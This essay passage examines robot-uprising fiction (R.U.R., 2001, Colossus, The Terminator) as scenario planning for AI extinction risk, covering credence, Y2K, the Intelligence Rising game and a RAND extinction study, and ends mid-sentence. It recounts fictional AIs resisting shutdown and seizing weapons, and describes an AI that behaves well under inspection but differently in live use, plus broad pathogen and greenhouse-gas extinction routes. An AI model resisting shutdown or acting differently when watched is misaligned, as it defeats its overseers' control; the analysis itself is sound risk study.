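# Does the robot uprising deserve credence? Science fiction as scenario planning for AI extinction risk

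## The robot-uprising story and what it means to believe it

A robot uprising is a plot in which machines turn on their makers, out of hatred, resentment or a desire to rule, and defeat them by force. Playwrights, novelists and film-makers have told versions of it for about a century, and these stories introduce many people to the idea that artificial intelligence (AI) might end the human race. Researchers and governments also discuss this possibility, which they call extinction risk from AI, meaning the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans, by any route and with or without hostile intent.

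People mix the two up all the time. Amnon Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers from a London think tank called the Sapience Project, complained that critics of AI risk kept attacking the plots of films. Some critics even attributed those plots to researchers who had taken pains to disown them. (The "singularity" of the title is a supposed turning point in history, after which machines or enhanced humans far outstrip present human intelligence.)

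### Five versions of the story

In Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), the earliest of the famous versions, the uprising never comes because the humans strike first. The novel describes a remote country that has destroyed nearly all its advanced machinery and keeps the remains in museums. It grew out of "Darwin among the Machines", a newspaper article Butler had published in New Zealand under the name Cellarius. Five centuries before the narrator arrives, an Erewhonian writer argued that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants ever had and would in time overtake people. The machines in the story have no motive. The writer admitted that all existing machines were harmless and feared only the "extraordinary rapidity" with which they were changing.

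A civil war followed, which reportedly halved the population. The anti-machinists invented several new weapons during the fighting, won the war, then wrecked the machines and burned the engineering books. They could instead have kept the harmless machines and watched for dangerous ones. Butler was writing satire, and it is hard to tell whether he thought the Erewhonians wise. Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels contain a similar ban. Big Think's *The 4 most terrifying AI systems in science fiction* recounts that humanity outlaws thinking machines after a war against them kills billions of people.

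Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, the forced labour that serfs owed their lords. In the play, an island factory makes Robots from artificial flesh rather than metal, assembles them much as a car plant assembles cars, and sells them as cheap workers. When human workers riot and smash the Robots, people give the Robots guns, and governments then buy them as soldiers. Meanwhile, Dr Gall, a company scientist, has secretly made a few hundred Robots more irritable and more human. Helena, the manager's wife, asked him to do it, hoping that such Robots would understand people better and could not hate them. Radius, one of the altered Robots, tells her, "I want to be master over people," and later leads the attack on the factory. Busman, who keeps the company's books, doubts that Gall's changes mattered, since they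 affected only one Robot in a million. He blames the number of Robots, and says that demand, not the management, determined it.

The Robots kill everyone except a builder named Alquist, whom Radius spares because he works with his hands. When Alquist later asks why they did it, Radius tells him to read history: "Slaughter and domination are necessary if you would be human beings."

Čapek is unusually specific about what people could have done instead. Universities petition for limits on production, but the shareholders refuse and governments want more Robots for their armies. Nobody demands a complete stop because, as Gall puts it, "No one has courage." Even after news of the revolt arrives, the managers plan to expand, with a factory in every country making Robots that will hate the Robots of every other country. Helena burns both copies of the manufacturing formula on the same morning that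 her husband is counting on it to bargain with the Robots, who cannot reproduce without it.

By then people have also stopped having children. Gall's only explanation is that the Robots have made humans superfluous. The play therefore contains two extinctions, a massacre and a slow dying-out without hostility. Later films mostly copied the massacre. Čapek thought critics dwelt too much on the machinery. Seton Hill University's page on *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* quotes his reply to them: "I was much more interested in men than in Robots."

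Stanley Kubrick and Arthur C. Clarke worked on a smaller scale in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spaceship bound for Jupiter, kills four of the five astronauts aboard. Mission planners have told HAL the real purpose of the voyage but kept it from the two astronauts who are awake. After HAL reports a fault that does not exist, the two discuss disconnecting the computer. HAL reads their lips and starts killing the crew before they can do so. The film leaves the cause of the breakdown open, but in Clarke's novels it is a conflict between HAL's duty to report accurately and its orders to keep the secret. On that reading, the planners could easily have prevented the breakdown by telling the two astronauts the truth. They could also have denied HAL control of the three sleeping astronauts' life support.

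In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), adapted from a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones, the machine does roughly what its makers asked. The US government gives a supercomputer, Colossus, control of its nuclear arsenal in order to prevent war. Colossus discovers a similar Soviet machine and links up with it. According to Big Think's summary of the plot, the two governments agree to cut the link, and the computers threaten to launch their missiles. After one explosion the governments give in, then try to disarm the missiles and fail. Colossus ends up ruling a world at peace. It promises its designer that he will come to love it, and he answers, "Never!" Colossus bears no grudge against anyone. Its makers deliberately gave it no off switch and put no person between it and the missiles, so that nobody could interfere with the deterrent.

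James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) starts from much the same arrangement and ends in a war of extermination. A company called Cyberdyne Systems builds Skynet, a defence network, for the US military, which trusts it with nuclear weapons. Skynet comes to see all people as a threat, starts a nuclear war and sends robots to hunt down the survivors. *Terminator 2* (1991) explains that Skynet acts in self-defence after it becomes conscious and its operators panic and try to shut it down. Here too, people could have kept the weapons out of the machine's reach. In the sequel, Miles Dyson, the engineer whose chip would make Skynet possible, gives up the technology when he learns what will follow and dies destroying his own research, but the war still comes in the third film (2003).

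Hatred is less common in these plots than their reputation suggests. Radius does resent his masters, but HAL and Skynet turn on people who are about to shut them down, Colossus carries out its instructions too thoroughly, and Butler's machines have no desires. Pure hatred appears in other stories, such as Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), in which a computer named AM kills all but five people and keeps those five to torture. The machines in the five stories discussed here usually don't wipe out humanity either. Skynet comes close, but only Čapek's Robots leave just one man alive. In three of the five stories (*R.U.R.*, *Colossus* and *The Terminator*), people armed the machines.

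### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who says "I don't believe in the robot uprising" could be denying any of three things.

The narrowest version of the belief is that the film plot will happen, with machines coming to resent or despise people and beating them in a war. Eden found that nearly all careful writers on AI risk reject this as anthropomorphic, meaning it projects human traits onto machines. Some of the plots also fail on their own terms. In *The Matrix* (1999), the machines farm human bodies for electricity, but Eden remarks that a potato would generate as much and cost a lot less to keep.

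The claim that AI could cause human extinction by some route is much broader. It includes a machine that kills people only because they are in the way of another goal, a machine that people use as a weapon, and an ending as quiet as the end of human births in *R.U.R.* Showing that the film plot is silly does not refute this broader claim. It is also a mistake to treat the popularity of *The Terminator* as evidence that AI could kill everyone.

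Another claim is that a society should prepare, either for the film plot or for extinction by another route. This claim is about what to do, so we cannot settle it from a probability alone. People insure houses they fully expect never to burn. Someone might think extinction from AI very unlikely and still want safety rules, because the loss would be total and the rules a small burden by comparison. It is also possible to think extinction fairly likely and see no preparation that would help.

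Preparation also takes time and effort, which Butler satirized in Erewhon. The colleges there teach "hypothetics", in which students imagine utterly strange and impossible situations and answer questions about them, as training for ordinary life. One student has spent fourteen years learning almost nothing but the subject's special language. Butler was mocking the teaching of Latin and Greek, but the satire applies equally to anyone who plans at great length for the wrong emergency.

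### What believing it would mean

Belief comes in degrees. *Credence* is how strongly a person believes a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone who thinks rain is slightly more likely than not might have a credence of 0.6 in rain. The question is therefore how much credence the robot uprising deserves. In ordinary speech, a person with a credence of 0.02 in some disaster does not believe in it, but a probability that small can still affect decisions, since almost nobody would board a plane with a 0.02 chance of crashing.

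Some of the numbers that people quote about AI are *conditional probabilities*, which measure how likely one thing is if another is true. For example, a person is unlikely to drown on any given weekend, but the risk is far higher if they go to sea in a storm. Two people can agree that extinction would be likely if somebody built a superintelligence, yet disagree widely about how likely extinction is, because one of them expects nobody to build it.

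A *superintelligence* is an AI that is better than humans at nearly every mental task. A phone can already beat any grandmaster at chess, and a superintelligence would have a similar lead in law, chemistry, business and persuasion. Eden describes it more loosely, as intelligence too high for IQ tests to measure meaningfully. An uprising does not strictly require a superintelligence, since Čapek's Robots, if Busman is right, win because they outnumber humans.

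An AI is *misaligned* when it pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. Similarly, a call centre that pays its staff for each call they finish gets short calls and angry customers. Colossus is probably the clearest case among the five machines, because it does end war but the result horrifies its makers.

A story about the future can serve as a scenario or a forecast. A *scenario* describes events that could happen, without claiming that they will. For example, a family might work out how it would pay the rent if one parent lost a job, without predicting the job loss. A *forecast* is a claim about what will happen, or how likely it is, and people can score it later. If a weather service gives a 30 percent chance of rain on many different days, anyone who keeps a record can check whether it rained on about three in ten of them.

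A film is at most a scenario, though journalists like to present the famous ones as forecasts that came true. *Cineplexity* (Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues, 2026), an NPR film feature from September, ran under the headline that Hollywood had seen the AI apocalypse coming. In their summary, they write that the old killer-AI films "feel more real than ever". They may well be right about how the films feel to audiences, but that doesn't make the films accurate forecasts. *Terminator 2*, released in 1991, dates its nuclear war to August 1997. The war didn't happen, so the film failed as a forecast, but that makes it no better or worse as a scenario.

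### AI in late 2026 and the points in dispute

The machines in the story have become less hypothetical. In late 2026, AI systems work as agents, programs that carry out many-step tasks without a person directing each step, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. Several laboratories, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, openly aim to build artificial general intelligence, a system that could do the full range of human mental work.

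Writers who start from the robot-uprising story have reached three positions. Some hold that dystopian fiction prepares societies for dangerous technology, regardless of how likely any particular plot is. Others hold that the danger is remote, because someone would first have to build the machine and nobody is obliged to. A third group replies to the second that laboratories are already building machines of this kind, and that an AI could kill everyone without resembling a film villain. The first view is compatible with either of the others.

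These positions differ on four questions. The first is whether a vivid, detailed story is evidence of how likely its ending is. The second is whether such stories have ever changed what governments and the public do. The third is whether the world can decline to build something feasible and tempting, as the Erewhonians did and Čapek's shareholders would not. The fourth is whether the stories themselves do harm, either by focusing attention on the wrong danger or by becoming part of the text AI systems learn from.

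## The case that dystopian fiction prepares societies for dangerous technology

The defenders of dystopian fiction argue that frightened readers take precautions, and that some of those precautions turn out to matter.

### The self-preventing prophecy

The American novelist David Brin's 1999 essay *The Self-Preventing Prophecy* gave the argument its best-known form. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) describes a state, led by Big Brother, that watches its citizens through screens in their homes. Brin argued that the novel made millions of readers determined to resist anything resembling Big Brother, and that Orwell may therefore have "helped make his own scenario not come true". He used the term *self-preventing prophecy* for a warning that helps to stop the thing it describes.

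He also credits *On the Beach*, *Dr. Strangelove* and *Fail-Safe* with making people more careful about accidental nuclear war, and thinks Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* and the film *Soylent Green* helped to avert some environmental damage. In a longer version of the essay, *George Orwell and the Self-Preventing Prophecy*, he adds *The China Syndrome*, Richard Preston's *The Hot Zone* and even Karl Marx's *Das Kapital*. But *Silent Spring*, *The Hot Zone* and *Das Kapital* are nonfiction and offered evidence that readers could check, so their success would show that a frightening book can help, but not that an invented story can.

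Ray Bradbury's *Fahrenheit 451* imagines firemen who burn books. The *Vision* page of his official website quotes him as saying of his work, "I was not predicting the future, I was trying to prevent it."

Brin's theory is about politics, and novels are one part of it. He argues that rulers throughout history have made ruinous decisions because they fooled themselves and silenced anyone who objected. People seldom notice their own mistakes but are good at noticing other people's. Science, courts, democracy and markets all work by letting rivals criticise each other openly. A dystopian novelist is another critic, who points out a mistake before anyone has made it. The theory implies that such novels do little good in a society like Orwell's Oceania, where nobody could publish them.

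### Imagining what past data lack

In *Science fiction's curious ability to predict the future*, a Spectator essay from December 2021, the historian Niall Ferguson observes that forecasters need past data to check their models, but the past holds few or no examples of some of the worst things that could happen. He says people can attach only "made-up probabilities" to disasters such as a nuclear war, a huge volcanic eruption or a new kind of AI-enabled tyranny, and he thinks they should try to imagine such disasters instead. Science fiction offers a large stock of what he calls "imagined discontinuities", sudden breaks that nobody would find by extending a trend.

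Ferguson is fairly sceptical of his own case. He asks how many policy decisions dystopias have influenced, and how many of those decisions were wise. He also adapts the economist Paul Samuelson's joke that falls in share prices had correctly predicted nine of the last five American recessions. Ferguson says science fiction has a similar record of predicting new technologies and a worse record of predicting the end of the world.

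Ferguson's evidence that the reading helps is his own experience. He says he recognised the COVID-19 pandemic in January 2020, sooner than most people, partly because he had spent 2019 reading these books. That may be true, but anyone who reads about plagues every year will eventually recognise one early. He also thinks the most far-sighted novels were often the less famous ones, such as John Brunner's *Stand on Zanzibar* (1968), which anticipated satellite television, electric cars and China's rise as America's rival. But a reader in 1968 had no easy way to know that Brunner's predictions were the ones to prepare for.

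In Scientific American's *What a Science Fiction Writer Knows about Predicting the Future* (2016), the science fiction novelist Kim Stanley Robinson compares the genre to the modelling people do when they plan their own lives. They imagine several possible futures, consider how each one feels, and work out what each would require of them now. No single future is fixed, so a reader needs "the whole spread of them". Robinson admits that these futures are guesses, and he distinguishes novelists, who describe what could happen, from futurologists, who say what will.

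Robinson also says he rolls his eyes at warnings about superintelligent AI, which he reads as metaphors for a feeling that technology has slipped out of human control. A reader can therefore believe that science fiction prepares people for the future and still think the AI takeover is one of its worse guesses.

In Reactor's *Beyond the Torment Nexus* (2025), the novelist Ruthanna Emrys finds that this preparation has a mixed record. (The "Torment Nexus" is an internet joke about a company that proudly builds the very thing a novel warned against.) Ursula Le Guin's *The Left Hand of Darkness* helped readers get used to looser gender roles and then bring them about. But the space colonies that Robert Heinlein and others promised never came, and Emrys blames physics and biology rather than a lack of will.

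She admits that there are no data to settle her real question, which is whether ordinary readers cope better with what comes next. Her best guess is that the genre helps people who learn from it to be humble about their plans and to expect change. She thinks people who are sure of what is coming, whether a career or the singularity, are likely to struggle.

### From a story to a safeguard

The argument has five steps. A story makes a danger vivid, gives it a name that everyone knows, and moves people to care about it. Their concern then leads to safeguards, and the safeguards avert the danger.

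A vivid fictional danger has to resemble the real one closely enough to be useful. Emrys wonders how many people, when COVID-19 arrived, remembered Mira Grant's zombie-plague novel *Feed* and took the virus more seriously, and how many noticed there were no zombies and decided they could go without a mask.

Dystopian fiction gives people a shared name for a danger, so someone who objects to a camera by saying "Big Brother" doesn't have to describe a police state first. But people have to use the name with some restraint, because those who hear the comparison every day will probably stop listening. Brin reports that visitors to the technology forum Slashdot invoked Orwell over wall-sized televisions and personality tests for high-school students.

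Readers also have to draw a useful lesson, and writers can't control that. When Nautilus magazine asked six science fiction authors about their influence on the world, Cory Doctorow said his first novel was about how horrific an economy built on personal reputation would be. He said many readers told him they were excited and planned to build the technology in it. Even readers who draw a useful lesson may have no power to act on it, and Ferguson thinks nightmarish visions have usually failed to move policymakers.

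People can fear a technology without knowing which safeguard to choose. Lois McMaster Bujold, another of the six, pointed out that fiction rewards drama while engineering rewards prudence, and that few people are good at both. A frightened public can also choose a bad remedy. Ferguson blames the appeasement of Germany in the 1930s partly on an exaggerated fear of bombers.

The last step holds only if the danger is real and the safeguards arrive in time. If a story had a 0.7 chance of getting through each of the five steps, given that it got through the earlier ones, it would avert the danger about one time in six (0.7^5 ≈ 0.17). That chance would easily justify the price of a $10 paperback, so the argument can hold even when success is unlikely. It is much weaker if the safeguards are expensive and the danger was imaginary.

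### A disaster that did not happen

Whether a warning works or is never needed, no disaster happens, so someone looking back sees the same uneventful history.

Imagine a person who starts with a credence of one third in each of three possibilities: the danger is imaginary, the danger is real and people will deal with it in time, or the danger is real and they won't. If nothing happens, the person can rule out the last possibility. Their credence in each of the other two rises to one half, because a quiet outcome was equally likely under both. Their credence that the danger was ever real has fallen from two thirds to one half, but they have no new evidence about which of the two remaining explanations is right.

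In the longer essay, Brin concedes that whether such works made a difference "can never be proved". He insists only that they got large numbers of people to pay attention, which covers the first three steps. He hopes that the last two followed.

Orwell is a difficult example for Brin. Aldous Huxley, who wrote *Brave New World*, told Orwell in an October 1949 letter that he doubted rule by "the boot-on-the-face" could last. Huxley expected rulers to find easier methods, such as pleasure and distraction. If he was right, Oceania was never a likely future, and Orwell deserves little credit for preventing it. Brin's claim of success also covers only the West, and Ferguson, who quotes the letter, doesn't think the world escaped. He describes state surveillance beyond anything Orwell dreamt of, and compares present-day China to Yevgeny Zamyatin's *We*, a novel about a city of glass apartments.

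Comparing countries where people could read *Nineteen Eighty-Four* with countries that banned it can't show what effect the book had, because a government that bans such a book is already the kind of government Orwell described.

### The Year 2000 bug

"Never" is probably too pessimistic for some warnings. The Year 2000 computer bug, or Y2K, is a good example of what evidence can do. Early programmers saved expensive memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might read "00" as 1900. By the late 1990s many people expected failures in banks, power stations and lifts on 1 January 2000. The United States spent an estimated $100 billion on preparations, and very little went wrong.

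The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), judged the American effort justified. The economist John Quiggin, in *The Y2K scare* (2005), concluded that most of the money spent worldwide, as much as $500 billion, was wasted. Neither was neutral, since the committee had spent almost two years pressing people to prepare and Quiggin had publicly called the scare overblown in 1999.

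Quiggin's best evidence comes from places that did little to prepare for Y2K. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country worked only on critical systems. A British group called Taskforce 2000 told travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the New Year. Computers in those countries kept working. Small businesses and schools that had done nothing had few problems, if any. The committee itself found the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising".

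Defenders of the effort reply that the unprepared were free riders. According to The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, software companies sent repairs all over the world, which protected people who had made no effort themselves. The Senate committee adds that many countries did hurried work in the last two months of 1999, and that some failures went unreported. On an official website, 32 countries listed no incidents, although reliable news services had reported problems in many of them.

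Quiggin has a good answer to the free-rider point. The alarming version of the story depended on vast numbers of devices that someone had to check one by one, and a software update written in California wouldn't fix an unchecked lift in Naples. His question about why Australia didn't just copy Italy is less convincing, because somebody has to write the repairs.

Several kinds of evidence could distinguish an averted disaster from a false alarm, and the most useful don't depend on what happened at New Year. Engineers can set the clock forward on an unrepaired machine and see whether it fails. Similar tests changed the forecast for embedded chips, the small processors inside other equipment. According to the Senate committee, experts in late 1998 and early 1999 expected 2 to 3 percent of these chips to fail, but testing in late 1999 put the figure at 0.001 percent, at least 2,000 times lower.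 Repair records also help if they show what each bug would have done, as do comparisons between similar organisations that prepared to different degrees, provided they account for shared repairs.

Writing predictions down is also valuable. The consultancy Gartner Group had estimated that 35 percent of Y2K failures would come during 1999, when many organisations' accounts moved into financial year 2000. Quiggin points out that nobody reported a critical failure that year, which was a strong hint about what would happen in 2000.

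The evidence suggests that the warning about old mainframe computers was sound and the warning about embedded chips was mostly false. Quiggin comes close to saying this in a later piece, *Y2K*, where he accepts that programmers in large organisations fixed many bugs. But he found no serious official attempt to compare the costs with the benefits afterwards, and he thinks incentives explain why so few people had argued for restraint beforehand. Officials who recommended a huge repair programme could credit it for the quiet New Year whether or not it was responsible, while those who recommended waiting would have been blamed for any failure.

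Y2K was also unusually easy to study, with a known fault, a fixed date and machines that anyone could test. Orwell's warning had none of these. AI falls somewhere in between, because researchers can test existing systems but not future ones.

### Brin on AI

Brin is more critical of stories about AI than his defence of dystopias might suggest. In an interview with George Dvorsky for Gizmodo, from about 2014, he distinguished useful cautionary tales from "cookie-cutter dystopias", which offer only clichés. His main example was Michael Crichton, who wrote *Jurassic Park* and *Westworld*. Crichton's characters blame the arrogance of scientists, but Brin objects that in every one of these plots somebody rushes a technology in secret, so no outsider can spot the mistake. A viewer who concludes that people shouldn't play God misses the useful lesson about the danger of secrecy.

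He has the same complaint about machines with glowing red eyes, from which audiences learn nothing about how a real AI might go wrong. He also thinks stories do harm when they teach that no democratic institution can ever be trusted, because people need working institutions to correct their errors. This view conflicts a little with his 1999 essay, in which he praised Hollywood for teaching suspicion of all authority.

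More recently, Brin has accused AI developers of thinking in clichés as well. In his part of *Is AI Like the Internet, or Something Stranger?* (Brin, Hanson and Godwin, 2024), he lists three futures they take for granted: a few companies and governments control the AIs, like feudal lords in rival castles; the AIs spread everywhere, like an invasive species; or they merge into one all-powerful Skynet. He thinks all three end badly, and that developers assume them because films and history books are full of them.

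Brin's alternative is again the open society. He wants separate AIs with identities of their own, and rewards for those that expose each other's faults, much as opposing lawyers do. But lawyers argue in front of a judge who can follow the argument and enforce a ruling. With AIs, people would need a way to assess accusations they couldn't check themselves, and the AIs would have to gain more from informing on each other than from conspiring. Brin's own page for his 2026 book, *AiLIEN MINDS*, mentions AIs that "collude and manipulate for advantage". Open criticism also works best when people survive a mistake and can correct it, as when a country repeals a bad law, and they couldn't do that after extinction.

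In an excerpt from the book, published as Metro Silicon Valley's *AI Risks, Jobs and the Future of Humanity*, Brin mocks the most confident predictors of doom but grants that "there are many valid concerns". He doubts that a pause in AI research could work. From fiction, he recommends the example of Walter Tevis's novel *Mockingbird*, in which a super-AI keeps people as pampered adolescents who forget how to read and are too distracted to have children. Brin calls this "a supremely gentle extinction", and it closely resembles the half of *R.U.R.* in which people stop having children. This kind of extinction involves no attack, so a public that had learned to watch for Skynet could easily miss it.

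## How planners use invented futures

Professional planners try to avoid that mistake through *scenario planning*. They work out a handful of different futures instead of one and test a present decision against each.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) traces scenario planning to the 1960s and to Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Kahn was known for thinking through nuclear wars in detail, and Stanley Kubrick took the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove* from his work. Pierre Wack, a planner at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, then adapted the approach for business. Wack's team had described futures in which oil suddenly became scarce and expensive, and Shell coped with the 1973 oil crisis much better than its competitors.

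That success made scenario planning famous, but one company is weak evidence that the method works, especially since business schools teach few case studies about firms whose scenarios missed a crisis.

### A power grid in four futures

The usual procedure has six steps. Suppose a national electricity company is wondering whether to let AI agents run its grid.

The planners first identify the decision, because a future that wouldn't change what anyone does is no use to them. The company could hand the grid over to AI and dismiss its control-room engineers, keep AI out altogether, or let AI run the grid while keeping enough engineers to take over by hand.

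Next they list the driving forces, meaning anything that could change how the decision turns out. These might include the price of electricity, new laws, cyberattacks, the number of engineers close to retirement, the pace of AI progress, and how well inspectors can tell a misaligned AI from an aligned one.

They then pick out the forces that matter most and are hardest to predict. Retirements matter a lot, but the company knows how old its engineers are, so retirements look the same in every future. The planners settle on the last two items in the list. Two uncertainties with two outcomes each give four futures, and the fourth step is to describe them:

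| | Inspectors can spot a misaligned AI | Inspectors can't spot one |
|---|---|---|
| **AI improves fast** | The AI runs the grid better than any engineer could, and inspectors catch its faults early. | The AI is superb on ordinary days. Nobody knows what it would do if the company tried to replace it. |
| **AI improves slowly** | The AI does the routine work and passes hard problems to engineers. | The AI makes rare, baffling mistakes that inspectors never saw coming. |

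In the fifth step, the planners try each option in each future. Dismissing the engineers works very well in the top left box but is reckless in both boxes on the right, where the company may need people who can run the grid without the AI. Keeping AI out is safe but wastes money in the boxes on the left. Using AI and keeping the engineers is never a disaster, though it costs more than necessary if everything goes well.

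Finally, planners name early signs of each future. If an AI behaved well when inspectors tested it but differently in live operation, the company would have reason to think it was heading for a future in the right-hand column.

The planners did all this without estimating a probability, but the company will likely need one eventually. Suppose the spare engineers cost $20 million a year and would prevent a blackout costing $2 billion. They are worth the money if the yearly chance of that blackout without them is above 1 percent. The scenarios helped the company notice that the blackout was possible and find a way to guard against it, but they don't establish whether the chance is 5 percent or 0.05 percent.

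A danger can also fall outside the grid. If the real threat is a foreign government's AI attacking the power stations, none of these four futures includes it. Planners can add more uncertainties, but each one doubles the number of futures. Five uncertainties produce 32, which is more than a board of directors will read.

Some writers on AI risk use scenarios more loosely, without a particular decision to test. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) classify ways in which AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans. They present these as possibilities that people can work to avoid, and hope that publishing them will build public support for prevention. Their approach is closer to Brin's self-preventing prophecy than to Wack's work at Shell. *AI 2027*, a well-known 2025 story about the coming years of AI, instead follows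 one main course of events in great detail.

### Why a film makes a poor plan

Shahar Avin, who studies catastrophic risks at the University of Cambridge, has compared fiction with other ways of exploring the future of AI, such as expert surveys, trend lines and workshops. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) lists four pressures that make fiction a less reliable guide.

Most obviously, fiction has to entertain. Writers need to earn a living, and Avin sees no reason why a story that sells should also be a useful guide to the future. Extreme outcomes sell particularly well, and of the electricity company's four futures, only the one at the top right would make a good film.

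Writers are also under pressure to give the AI a body, because audiences can follow a robot more easily than an algorithm or a computer network. As a result, robots get most of the attention. Most people who remember Skynet, the defence network in the Terminator films, picture the robot played by Arnold Schwarzenegger.

Avin's third complaint is a lack of diversity. Science fiction has given some marginalised writers a voice, but a few very popular works take most of the audience, so people have heard of a much narrower range of futures than writers have imagined.

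Finally, audiences and critics tell writers whether a story is good, but hardly anyone checks whether it prepared people for what happened. James Cameron didn't have to explain why August 1997 passed without the nuclear war predicted in Terminator 2. Avin thinks this lack of checking may do limited harm, partly because experts who set out to predict AI have also done badly.

He still values fiction for its unrestrained imagination and because almost anyone can write it. But he objects that stories about AI are "overly abundant" while realistic role-play exercises are few. He also worries about what the biologist Drew Endy calls "the half pipe of doom", in which people focus only on utopias and dystopias and ignore the futures in between.

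Planners have weaknesses of their own. Avin notes that panels of experts are prone to groupthink and conservatism, and a planner with a paying client may hesitate to describe a future in which the client is the villain. Čapek had no such client when he wrote about the shareholders in *R.U.R.*

### Stories written to order

Some organisations have tried to get the imagination of fiction and the discipline of planning together, by commissioning stories about decisions they face.

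Brian David Johnson developed *science fiction prototyping* while he was a futurist at the chip-maker Intel, and described it in a 2011 book. The writer starts with a real piece of science and an ordinary world, then introduces the technology and follows what it does to people's lives. At some point the characters have to adapt or fix something. Afterwards the writer and the engineers discuss what they learned and what they might build differently. For Johnson, this discussion is the reason for writing the story. Intel had a practical interest in the method because a chip takes years to get from design to sale.

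The French defence ministry recruited a group of science fiction writers and illustrators called the Red Team. From 2020 to 2023 they worked with scientists and military officers to imagine threats France might face between 2030 and 2060. One scenario involves a nation of pirates living at sea. In another, people live inside personalised bubbles of information and no longer agree on what is real. The ministry published some of the scenarios and kept others secret, so outsiders can't easily tell whether any of them changed what the armed forces bought or how they trained.

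### Intelligence Rising

Avin thought the world needed better role-play exercises about AI, and he helped create one. In the early version, players took roles such as president or head of a technology company and did what they thought that person would do. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) reports more than 30 events with 3 to 70 players. Avin and his colleagues wanted players to be realistic without being too cautious, so they suggested that one action in ten should be something the player thought only 10 percent likely. One game ended in 2035 with 17.1 percent unemployment, a basic income that kept most people content, and a newly built artificial general intelligence. Sources in the game gave estimates of 25 to 75 percent for the chance that it was safe.

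The best argument for role-play comes from forecasting research that Avin and colleagues cite. Experts who only imagined themselves in other people's positions predicted decisions in conflicts very poorly. When people took on the roles and interacted, their group decisions matched the real ones much more often. The researchers could check the predictions because the conflicts had known outcomes, but nobody yet knows how a race to build very powerful AI will end.

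The later version, *Intelligence Rising*, has firmer rules. Four teams play two governments, the United States and China, and two technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. In each two-year turn, a team chooses two policies and decides which AI research to pursue, in public or in secret, without knowing the other teams' choices. A facilitator then works out the results. Research moves along a fixed tree of technologies towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

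When a team deploys such a system, a dice roll usually decides whether it is safe. If several teams deploy one, each has to roll, and a single unsafe system leads to a bad ending for everyone. With three teams and an 80 percent chance of safety for each, the world would avoid that ending only about half the time (0.8^3 ≈ 0.51).

Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Companies in the games spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, but often neglected it in their own research. The side losing the race quite often attacked the leader to stop it. In a few games, players agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, but someone commonly cheated. No team delayed deployment because of safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. In at least 25 of the games,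 most of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to.

These results are a poor basis for a forecast. The designers wrote the rules so that companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early, so it isn't surprising that governments in the game usually acted late. The refusal to delay is more striking, but the players faced no real danger, and teams gained little by waiting on the final turn. The same three people helped design the game, ran it and interpreted the results, which they acknowledge. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games.

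The facilitators came away from the games more worried about a war between states over AI. Most of the trouble came from people who feared that someone else would get the AI first, but a player who had prepared for Skynet would have been watching the machines.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

Kahn's old institute has since applied scenario thinking to extinction itself. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, worked with an engineer and a mathematician on a report called *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and described the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

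The three sceptics began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat", because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too spread out. Then they tried to disprove it. They set aside whether an AI would want to kill everyone and considered only whether it could. The collapse of civilisation didn't count as extinction if anyone survived.

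The test was fair in one respect, since a single convincing scenario would have refuted the hypothesis. But failing to find one could also mean that three people had run out of ideas, and the word "conclusively" made the hypothesis hard to refute.

The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. They considered a government giving AI a role in launch decisions, an AI deceiving leaders or feeding them false data, and an AI breaking into the control systems. According to ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), the team concluded that strict safeguards prevent AI from causing a launch "at present", but that this could change.

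Vermeer also argues that even if safeguards failed and an AI fired all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the farmland.

The team worried more about disease. Vermeer points out that a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To reduce the population to 4,000, a disease would have to spare only about one person in two million. The team thought that a combination of engineered pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. It would be harder for the attacker to reach communities that had cut themselves off.

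Vermeer calls this "a plausible extinction threat", but the report's wording is more guarded. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes a passage in which the team say they couldn't determine whether extinction was likely by this route, but "cannot rule out the possibility". According to ABC News, in the report's scenario, humans oversee and carry out such an attack, rather than an AI acting alone.

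Vermeer thinks ordinary global warming would not be enough to cause human extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But factories can make greenhouse gases that are far more potent than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the weight of plastic produced each year, would make the whole planet uninhabitable, even for isolated villages that could avoid a virus.

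The team called this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The Sociable reports that they hesitated because they couldn't see what AI would contribute. Somebody would still have to make an enormous quantity of gas without inspectors noticing.

They also accepted that an attacker could combine methods. A pathogen would not need to kill more than 99 percent of people if nuclear weapons then hit the places where survivors gathered. Because of this possibility, they only narrowly upheld the starting hypothesis.

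Whatever the method, the team thought an AI would need four capabilities:

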